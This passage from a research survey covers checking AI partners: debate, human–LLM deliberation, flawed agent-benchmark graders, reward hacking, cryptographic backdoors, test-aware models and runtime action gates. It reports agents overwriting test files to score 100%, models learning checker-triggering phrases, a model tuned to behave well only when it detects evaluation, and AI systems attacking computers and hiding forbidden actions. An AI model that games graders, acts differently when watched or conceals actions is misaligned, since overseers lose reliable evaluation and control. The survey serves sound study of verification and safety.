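Beth Barnes had raised a more basic objection in 2020, the obfuscated arguments problem. The opponent in the example can find the wrong half because it can add. But suppose a partner supports a false conclusion with 1,000 statements, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong, but if it attacks a statement at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. The user can't just side with an opponent who insists there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the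 same of a good argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), the opponent estimates the probability that each statement is true and no longer has to find the flaw. The partner must then dispute one of these estimates. An honest partner can always win if it can break its claim into solvable parts in a stable way, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the estimates. Even if the argument is obfuscated, an honest opponent wins on average against a dishonest partner, using about as much computation as the partner.

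The protocol achieves this by rejecting unstable arguments, including those for true conclusions, because it can't distinguish them from unstable arguments for false ones. It therefore can't benefit from a partner that is right but has only an unstable argument. In the 2009 terminology, the check is sound on average but may not be well designed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same condition, known in complexity theory as fractional block sensitivity. This is roughly a count of the separate ways to overturn a conclusion by changing some of the statements behind it, so a lower count means a more stable argument. If all 1,000 statements must be true, changing any one of them overturns the conclusion, and the count is 1,000. If only a majority must be true and 700 are, at least 200 must change to overturn it, and the count is 700/200, or 3.5.

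Stability may also make the opponent unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi return to a single partner, for computations that use human judgments along the way. Their proofs work if the result survives changes to a small fraction of those judgments, or if the judgments have a suitable algebraic structure. The first condition makes false reports easier to catch. Suppose a computation uses a million judgments. If a single false report can change the result, 300 random checks will almost certainly miss it, but if changing the result takes at least 10,000 false reports, the same number of checks will catch one about 95% of the time.

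Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges did better with two opposing models than with a single adviser, but gained relatively little over having no help. Those models had not been trained for debate. Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs and found that training made judges more accurate in debates but not with a single adviser.

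### A person who may get the check wrong

The formal results on debate treat human judgments as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead consider a person who carries out the check and may make mistakes. The partner is a large language model (LLM), which the person questions over a limited number of rounds. Three numbers describe each round:

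- q is the highest probability with which a false claim can pass the check if the person carries it out correctly, whatever the LLM does.
- c is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest LLM gives an adequate answer when the claim is true.

The check catches a false claim if the person works correctly and the check exposes the error, which together have probability at least c(1 − q). A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

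q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This allows for the worst case, in which every mistake lets the false claim through.

The person keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects if the rounds run out first. With q = 1/2 and δ = 5%, a person who never makes mistakes needs five passed checks, while one who gets each check right with probability 0.9 needs six.

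Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the LLM adapts its answers to everything that has happened. If the claim is false, the score rises to 1/q̄ times its value with probability at most q̄ and otherwise falls to zero, so it doesn't grow on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Second, the person accepts a true claim from an honest LLM with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed.

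Each extra round therefore protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The review must be long enough to reject most false claims and short enough to accept most true ones. In one of their examples, any length from two to eleven rounds keeps false acceptance below 10% and true acceptance above 80%. In other cases, no length meets both targets.

### Checking a schedule

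The running example is a conference schedule that an LLM claims is free of conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for example that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the LLM for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

Suppose the list has 20 requirements and a faulty schedule breaks only one. A random check passes with probability 0.95. The organiser needs 59 passes to push the risk of false acceptance below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁸ is about 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. Suppose instead that the schedule is fine, but in each round the LLM has a 1% chance of citing the wrong entry. The schedule passes all 59 rounds with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. If the 1% comes from the organiser's own mistakes instead, q̄ rises to 0.9505 and the organiser needs 60 passes, so a correct schedule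 again has about a 55% chance of being accepted.

Checking each of the 20 requirements once is much better than drawing them at random. A sound schedule is accepted with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A faulty one is accepted only if the organiser makes a mistake on the broken requirement, which happens at most 1% of the time. Random draws repeat some requirements, so 59 draws cover only 19 of the 20 on average.

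The organiser can do better still by rejecting a schedule only when a requirement fails twice in a row. If mistakes are independent, a sound schedule then passes 99.8% of the time, while the risk of accepting a faulty one rises only to about 2%. But mistakes may not be independent, since an organiser who misreads an ambiguous record once will probably misread it the same way again.

Random checks are more useful when every false claim violates many requirements. If a faulty schedule always broke at least five of the 20 requirements, eleven passes would be enough, and a sound schedule would be accepted about 90% of the time. Interactive proofs and Freivalds' check of a matrix product create this situation by design.

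Longer lists require more passes. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who gets each check right with probability 0.9. Even if every round uses a random draw, the organiser would need 332 passes but has time for only 20 rounds. The organiser may prefer to follow up on suspicious entries, but the LLM's answers could steer those questions towards harmless ones, so follow-up questions earn no credit. If only one round in five uses a random draw, the organiser would need 1,663 passes.

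### Many small checks or one large one

Going through the whole list worked because each requirement was easy to check. A person may not be able to do even one check of a long proof or calculation reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two 20 × 20 matrices. The reviewer can multiply the matrices directly or run five of Freivalds' checks, each with a fifth of the effort. The targets are to accept at most 5% of incorrect products and at least 90% of correct ones.

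| Method | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five of Freivalds' checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

A reviewer who multiplied the matrices perfectly would catch every error, but in this example the reviewer succeeds only 93.8% of the time, and a mistake in the multiplication may let a wrong product through. Each of Freivalds' checks misses at most half of all errors, and five in a row rarely miss one. Four checks would leave too much risk of false acceptance, and six would reject too many correct products. Multiplying the matrices twice would cut the risk of false acceptance to 0.4% but lower the chance of accepting a correct product to 88%.

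Small checks thus have the advantage only if they are much easier to do. The difficulty figures for each task are assumed, not measured, and if the mental load of direct multiplication were half as large, that method would also meet both targets. The example also assumes that a fifth of the effort is enough to do a small check as carefully as possible. A reviewer who needed more time for each check would lose part of the advantage.

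### Language models in the reviewer's place

Zhang and colleagues have so far tested only simulations, not people. A second language model played the reviewer and could accept, reject or challenge the partner's argument. They recorded how often the reviewer accepted the partner's first answer unchanged. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

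| Questions | Partner and reviewer | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
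| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the GPQA questions, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was good evidence that an answer was right. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

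They also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers. It accepted 9% when Sonnet was also told that the reviewer was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance. Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, perhaps because Sonnet made those mistakes on the hardest questions, where Haiku was also weakest.

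None of these rates can serve as q or c in the theorems. The reviewing models followed no prescribed checks and kept no score, and two styles of deception don't cover every strategy an LLM might use. A success rate averaged over many human reviewers wouldn't be enough either, because c has to hold after every possible conversation, and an LLM could give accurate answers but present them so confusingly that the reviewer makes more mistakes than usual. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which people would get the same claims, tools and total time. It would compare one large check with a series of small ones, with the evidence either laid out in advance or supplied on request.

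## How far checks on AI agents depart from the tasks they stand for, 2025–2026

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, so it can edit files or change a booking as well as answer questions. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic graders. Each grader is a verification predicate that reads what the agent left behind, such as messages, files or a database, and outputs pass or fail. A pass is meant to show that a goal such as "the bug is fixed" has been met. Without a proof that the grader is sound, researchers have to measure its errors. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found seven in which a pass did not reliably mean success.

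### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes the agent on these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end. The empty-response agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

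Juba and Sudan used such a silent partner in 2009 as a sanity check on goals. For a goal to be nontrivial, the user must fail often with this partner on infinitely many inputs, but not necessarily on all of them, so the condition allows some successes like those on 38% of the airline tasks. A benchmark needs a stricter standard because every undeserved pass adds to the score. But the 2009 condition is stricter in another way, because it covers everything the user might do without help, while the experiment tries only one idle run.

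The silent agent could expose either a bad grader or a trivial goal. If the airline only wants its database left unchanged, the agent has met the goal and the grader is right. If the airline wants an agent to look up the rules and refuse the request, the grader is unsound. Zhu and colleagues take the second view because the silent agent cannot interpret ticket rules.

The fault persisted in the successor, τ²-bench. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found 24 in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. For 23 of these, the grader checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. Benchmark designers can avoid this. On *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that uses no tools and always gives the same uninformative reply succeeds on none of 397 tasks.

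A grader can reject the idle agent and still accept flawed solutions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also submitted near-misses, which are reference solutions with one step left out or one value slightly changed. On 33 of the 146 tasks, the grader failed the idle agent but passed at least one near-miss. On average, the graders for these 33 tasks rejected only 53% of the near-misses.

### Wrong patches that pass and right ones that fail

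SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix software. Each task gives the agent a bug report from an open-source project, and the grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django that changes how the function "escape" formats its output. The developers' patch also updates a second function to keep the two consistent. A patch that omits the second change passes every test, because the tests check only the output of "escape" and never run the URL-processing code that depends on it.

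*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two measurements of how often wrong patches pass the tests. In a manual review of 251 patches from an agent running GPT-4, 12.75% were wrong but passed. In a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong on average. These figures apply to particular agents, and they would be low even with weak tests if the agents seldom wrote wrong patches that the tests miss.

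Soundness must hold for every partner, so trying to fool the tests is a better way to measure it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an experiment that did this on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On the first attempt, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 18.4% of the tasks. With repeated attempts, the figure rose to 28.5%.

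Some agents can pass by tampering with the grader instead of fixing the code. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password, so Zhu and colleagues could score 100% by replacing the tests with a trivial one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% without solving any tasks on three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, whose graders ran inside a container that the agent or its patch could modify. These graders lacked a protection found in Juba and Sudan's model, where the partner can send the user messages but cannot rewrite the user's program.

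Tests can also reject correct work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls the developers' tests necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that correct patches can fail. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for features not mentioned in the task description in another 18.8%.

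One of these tasks requires a tool to display Python type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 or so flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

A test that rejects most correct solutions can partly measure memory, since an agent may still pass if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

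OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviewers found some tests too strict and others so thin that incomplete work could pass. By then the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If the engineers are right, the best-scoring model passed broken tasks that made up at least 14% of the benchmark.

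In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence in 33 studies. They warn that adding tests may expose missed faults but also reject valid alternative fixes. In one of those studies, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' own, so a grader that treats every difference from the reference as an error would reject some of them.

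### Right answers in the wrong form

Even checking a mathematical answer against a known solution can go wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that a program that matches text by rules may reject "180 minutes" when the reference says "3 hours". In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured such errors without anyone having to judge the answers. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection had to be a mistake. She also made changes that had to make an answer wrong. Four widely used checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

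The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two settings of the same software library gave different results on nearly half. In one of these settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a correct answer could fail because of a full stop at the end. These rates don't measure how many of a model's correct answers the checkers would reject in practice, because models don't use all the variants equally often.

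A fourth checker allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it judged when the correct number was 10,000 or more. Its average false acceptance rate on these answers was 16%, which obscures that anyone who knows the rule can give wrong answers only where the checker will accept them.

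False refusals matter less when the user can try again. A well-designed verifiable goal requires only that some run with a helpful partner can pass. If an answer fails because of a full stop, the partner can resend it without one, but not on a benchmark that grades only one attempt.

### When the check is also the reward

Developers also use these checks to train models, rewarding each answer that passes. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate a and refuses right ones at a rate r. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability a, so the advantage of being right is

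J = 1 − a − r.

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training improves a model when J is positive and makes it worse when J is negative. As long as J stays positive, errors mainly slow the learning down. Gupta and Joshi collected these error rates, from which J follows:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
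| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

All three should therefore still teach a model something, if their errors are random. Models can tolerate a great deal of random error. In one experiment in the survey, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered J to 0.2, yet the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, so J alone does not determine the outcome.

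Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reached only 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study, the judge was a language model that often accepted phrases that sound like the start of an argument. After training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In a third study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

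These results make the 2009 standard of soundness seem less excessive. A low error rate on one agent's answers may be good enough for grading that agent, but training searches for an agent that passes, so it may find answers that the checker wrongly accepts. But false acceptance doesn't always do harm. In one study of weak coding tests, the training score rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed, so the tests inflated the score without making the model worse.

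False refusals usually do less harm and are often easier to fix. One study in the survey raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5 by restoring rewards for correct answers that the rules had rejected. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small language model to correct these false refusals during training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes many checker errors as fixable engineering problems and distinguishes them from wrong reference answers. Better matching cannot fix a wrong reference answer, because the checker would then match the wrong answer more reliably.

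### What a conversation can prove

Many tasks have no grader, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues built Veritas, a system in which a coding agent writes one. The agent sees the task and its starting state, but no solution or attempts at the task. They compared Veritas's graders with ones the same agent and model wrote without the added instructions.

In one task, a bank customer named Yuki Nakamura asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent serving her should verify her identity, check her transactions and tell her that she qualifies. By the end, the database should also contain her application for another card. The grader receives the conversation and copies of the database from before and after it.

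The researchers took a successful run and removed two messages, the agent's call to log the identity check and the reply to that call. The benchmark's grader fails the altered run, even though the agent still asks for Nakamura's details, she still gives her date of birth and address, and her application still reaches the database.

The grader from the plain coding agent passed the altered run because it accepted either a new verification record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identifying details and the customer supplied some. The Veritas grader failed the altered run because it accepted only the record. Both graders passed the original run and failed an empty one.

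The conversation shows that the customer gave a date of birth, but not that the bank has a record of the check. If the bank's goal includes that record, the history should include the before-and-after copies of the database, and these should settle whether the record exists, whatever the agent wrote. But the agent creates the record with a tool call, and could do so without comparing the details carefully. The Veritas grader therefore still uses the conversation for things the database can't show, such as whether the agent looked up the transactions.

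MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated medical records. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that whenever an agent tries to change a record, the system replies that it has carried out the request, although no code makes the change. The designers documented this simplification, but not where the agent could read it. Because the history contains no resulting state, the grader uses the reply as evidence, and a pass means only that the agent sent the right request.

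A database is also only as reliable as the tools that write to it. In τ²-bench, the description of a tool for topping up mobile data says that the line must be active, but the code that enforces this is switched off. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs in which an agent tops up a suspended line, and the grader passed every one. When the researchers repaired the tool, the grader failed the runs.

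### Records, fresh observation and known runs

One way to get better evidence is to have something other than the agent keep the record. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this to messages between agents, such as "the tests passed" or "a manager approved this refund". A separate service that the agent cannot control logs the agent's actions, and each claim comes with the relevant log entries. The receiver marks a claim as proven only if those entries support it, so a claim that rests on the agent's own report stays unproven.

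Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. With a standard message protocol and without these records, the receiver accepted all 712. With the records, it rejected 626, accepted 76 with a warning that they were unproven, and accepted 10 without a warning. In all ten, the sender cited tests that had passed before somebody changed the code, after which they failed. The method also moves the user's trust to the logging service, which must be honest and keep its keys safe.

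Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a system in which an agent's report is never enough to mark a task complete. A separate checker examines new screenshots for the requested change and for damage to anything the user wanted left alone. The new screenshots show whether a result still holds, which a log of past events cannot. The checker also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so that the agent isn't credited with a state that already existed. On 36 tasks, the system met more of the users' requirements than ordinary agents did, but used more computation. In a study with 37 people, participants trusted it more and felt more able to recover from errors. They all saw the same replayed outcomes, so the study measured their confidence, not the checker's accuracy.

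A third remedy is to test the grader on runs already known to have succeeded or failed. Zhu and colleagues used this method to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader had checked only for the command "SLEEP" in the log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, which had inflated scores by 32.5%. Trial runs also exposed a shortcut in another attack, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

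Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested graders systematically. For each task, they required the reference solution to pass and a run that did nothing to fail. On some benchmarks they also added near-misses, which had to fail, and harmless variations, which had to pass. These tests found faults even in carefully made graders. DeepSWE's hand-written checks gave full marks on 36 of 106 tasks to a reference patch with one block of changes missing. On MCP-Atlas, a language model judging the same answer twice gave different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks.

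The researchers then used the known runs to score the graders that Veritas wrote, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, and the best of seven other systems scored 0.73. That 0.06 lead is smaller than the 0.08 difference between two runs of the other system. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, Veritas led 0.47 to 0.39. Its graders there were too strict, failing 97% of idle runs but passing only 45% of the reference solutions. The official graders in the audit were more often too lenient. The researchers also tried having Veritas test each new grader on artificial wrong runs while writing it, but this did not improve agreement enough to keep.

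A grader can sometimes create a test with a known answer, as the program checkers of the 1980s did. One scientific task asks for a program that uses ultrasonic signals to locate damage on a plate 40 centimetres square. The agent starts with a placeholder that always returns the centre. The plain coding agent's grader fed the program only signals from an undamaged plate, for which no location is correct, and accepted any point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas grader altered the signals to imitate damage at three selected points, each 5.7 centimetres from the centre, and required an answer within 3 centimetres of each point. The reference solution located all three, and the placeholder failed on the first.

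## Goals about the partner's inner workings and future conduct, 2022–2026

A grader that reads a database or runs a patch judges work that an agent has already done. Often the user also wants to know what its partner will do next. The strong printing goal of 2009 is a simple case. In Juba and Sudan's formula, a printer A in state γ meets this goal if, for every text x,

A(γ, Print x) = (γ′, x) for some state γ′.

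The printer must be ready to print any text the user might send next. The formula puts no condition on γ′, so it allows a printer that handles one text and then jams. Juba and Sudan's verbal description, however, requires the printer to respond correctly every time, so the condition must also hold in γ′ and in every state that later print commands lead to.

No finite history can certify either version. The printer with a hidden counter could print 500 correct pages and still fail on the next.

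Allowing only helpful printers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a printer jams at page 501 unless the user sends a secret maintenance command, which clears any jam and permanently switches off the page counter. This printer is helpful because a user that sends the command first can always get it to print everything. A user that doesn't know the command gets the same 500 pages as it would from a reliable printer.

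### What 300 good pages establish

Testing can still give statistical evidence. If a printer spoils a share p of the texts from some source, it prints 300 random texts from that source correctly with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is about 4.9%, so 300 passes rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on how common bad printers are, so it need not be 95%.

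Lower failure rates take more tests to detect. A printer that spoils one text in 1,000 passes all 300 tests about 74% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that catching a fault of rate ε with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε random tests. By this rule, a 95% chance of catching the printer's fault takes 2,996 tests. Excluding a failure rate of one in a trillion with the same confidence would take about three trillion.

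The calculation assumes that the printer is memoryless, so that its 501st response follows the same rule as its first. It also assumes that later texts come from the same source as the tests. Srivastava's example of a broken second assumption is a self-driving car that meets snow rarely in testing but constantly in the hands of an owner in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of test trips with snow, δ the share in actual use, and L the extra harm per trip that an unsafe car does in snow. After m tests, any method of estimating the harm in use has an average error of at least

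(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either a safe car or one that is unsafe only in snow. With snow on one test trip in 10,000 and on half of the owner's trips, 1,000 tests and L = 1, the error is at least 11 percentage points. The reason is that about 90% of such test series contain no snow at all. A tester who knew where the owner lived could simply test in snow, so the result matters most when nobody knows which conditions to look for.

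### Flaws that someone has hidden

Someone who trains a model for others can choose those conditions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism for changing the program's answer. The company can now sell customers a service that alters a few digits of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

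One way to build the backdoor is with a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given document but anyone can check. The program tests whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can add such a backdoor to any model. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Even a customer who has seen several altered applications can't produce a new one.

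An inspector who could read the program might notice the signature check. However, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor in two simple kinds of model from an inspector who has the training data and all the weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. One kind combines many random wave-like functions of the input, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The inspector could tell the resulting model from one trained without tampering only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be hidden this way with other popular training methods.

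The result also limits anyone's ability to certify that a model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input don't change its answer. If a training method allows such a backdoor, a robust model may be indistinguishable from one where every input can be changed slightly to produce a wrong answer.

A user can try to remove a backdoor without finding it, but each method has limits. The user can supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the trainer ran the training method correctly. This works for a user who buys only computing power, but not for one who relies on the trainer to choose the training method. The user can also train the model a little further, but this may leave the backdoor intact. Adding random noise to every input works only if the user knows roughly how large a change activates the backdoor, and too much noise makes the model useless.

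Attackers are also limited in what they can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the bad behaviour. If training can pick up the hidden rule from these labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In experiments on four language models, both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded when the rule was learnable and stayed at chance when it was not.

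The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an incident, and the bank has none before something goes wrong. Kaneko's theorem therefore helps a defender recover the rule behind a backdoor they have already seen operate, but not discover one they haven't.

### Partners that respond to signs of a test

A model can also come to behave differently under test without an attacker causing it. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another is meant to take as few steps as possible, and it follows the safe path only where guardrails are dense. Both pass every test, but in actual use half of the layouts have no guardrails, and in those the second agent takes a shortcut through the lava.

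By his theorem, no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish two systems that have different aims but respond identically throughout, including to any clue that they are being tested. To show that ordinary training can produce such a system, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signals an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

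The theorem is conditional, and Santos-Grueiro still considers tests useful for finding concrete failures and measuring how well a system complies under the conditions tested. He also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use. If a system's input carries I bits of information about whether it is under test, the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I), or 10 percentage points when I = 0.005. A developer can therefore learn more from tests that closely resemble real use. But the system's memory counts as input here, so a printer that counts its pages may have enough information to distinguish testing from use.

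### Whether checking each result is enough

Perhaps a user that wants printed pages doesn't need to certify its partner, the printer. It can check each page as it comes out and try another printer if page 501 is blank. Goldreich and colleagues showed that a user can succeed this way over an endless run without establishing that its current partner is reliable. On this view, a printer with a hidden counter is harmless until it spoils a page, and a partner with bad aims that passes a sound check on every job has still done every job. A developer who retrains a model every month can also keep using the same sound check of its results, rather than certifying its inner workings again each time.

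The argument is convincing when the user sees each failure in time and can recover from it. But the bank may not discover a bad loan until years after paying out the money, and a company whose AI agent deletes the only copy of its records cannot get them back. Someone choosing 500 printers for a new office needs to judge future pages before there are any to inspect.

Some questions are about the partner itself. An agent that gets around a restriction on its file access may have misread an instruction, or training may have rewarded it for ignoring restrictions, and the two causes need different fixes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of this kind have become more pressing at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they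 were not allowed to take. The investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

Checking each result also assumes that the user can judge it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in practice checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, published the same year by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the claim that checking is always easier. The halting problem supports Wentworth, since anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Problems in NP are not evidence against him, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose answers are easy to check.

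Wentworth's everyday example was the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows cool air at the buyer but also pumps indoor air outside, which draws warm air into the house elsewhere. Wentworth thought this was a serious defect that buyers overlook, while Christiano thought the defect was smaller.

The halting problem refutes only the claim that checking is always easier than building. A user who needs a program that halts can reject any program without a proof that it does, much as Juba and Sudan's user rejects theorems without proofs. Christiano's claim is about the cases engineers usually meet, where it is plausible, at least for faults that show up in use. But Wentworth's point, that building a simple printer that always works is easier than certifying a stranger's printer, is stronger when the goal concerns the future conduct of an unknown machine.

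### Certifying each action in advance

If a failure would be irreversible, the user has to check an action before it happens. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies machines in which an untrusted planner, such as a language model, proposes actions to a gate. The gate either allows an action or hands control to a fallback that engineers have certified separately. The paper examines when the safety of the whole system depends on the gate alone.

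Testing each proposal separately is not enough. Suppose the test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the planner keeps proposing actions until one passes. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the test has a 40% chance of admitting one within ten attempts and a 92% chance within fifty. This can happen even if the planner isn't hostile, because such planners normally retry after a refusal.

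Wan and colleagues instead have the gate compute a set of permitted actions from its own observations. If the probability that this set contains at least one unsafe action is at most α, then no planner can get an unsafe action through with probability above α, even one that has access to the machine's true state and picks the worst action in the set. They also prove that no weaker condition on the gate gives this guarantee for every planner.

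To build such a set, the gate lists every state consistent with its observations and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose a robot's sensors show that one of two corridors is blocked, but not which. The gate then forbids both corridors and may permit only waiting. Worse sensors would make the robot wait more often but would not make it less safe. If there is a 99% chance that the true state stays on the list throughout, and the engineers' safety argument leaves a 0.5% risk, the total risk is at most 1.5%. Developers can replace the planner at any time without changing this limit.

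The guarantee fails if the planner has another route to the motors, or if the gate skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence. It also requires engineers to know which actions are safe in which states. They can often work this out for a robot arm, but it is much harder for an agent that writes emails or software.

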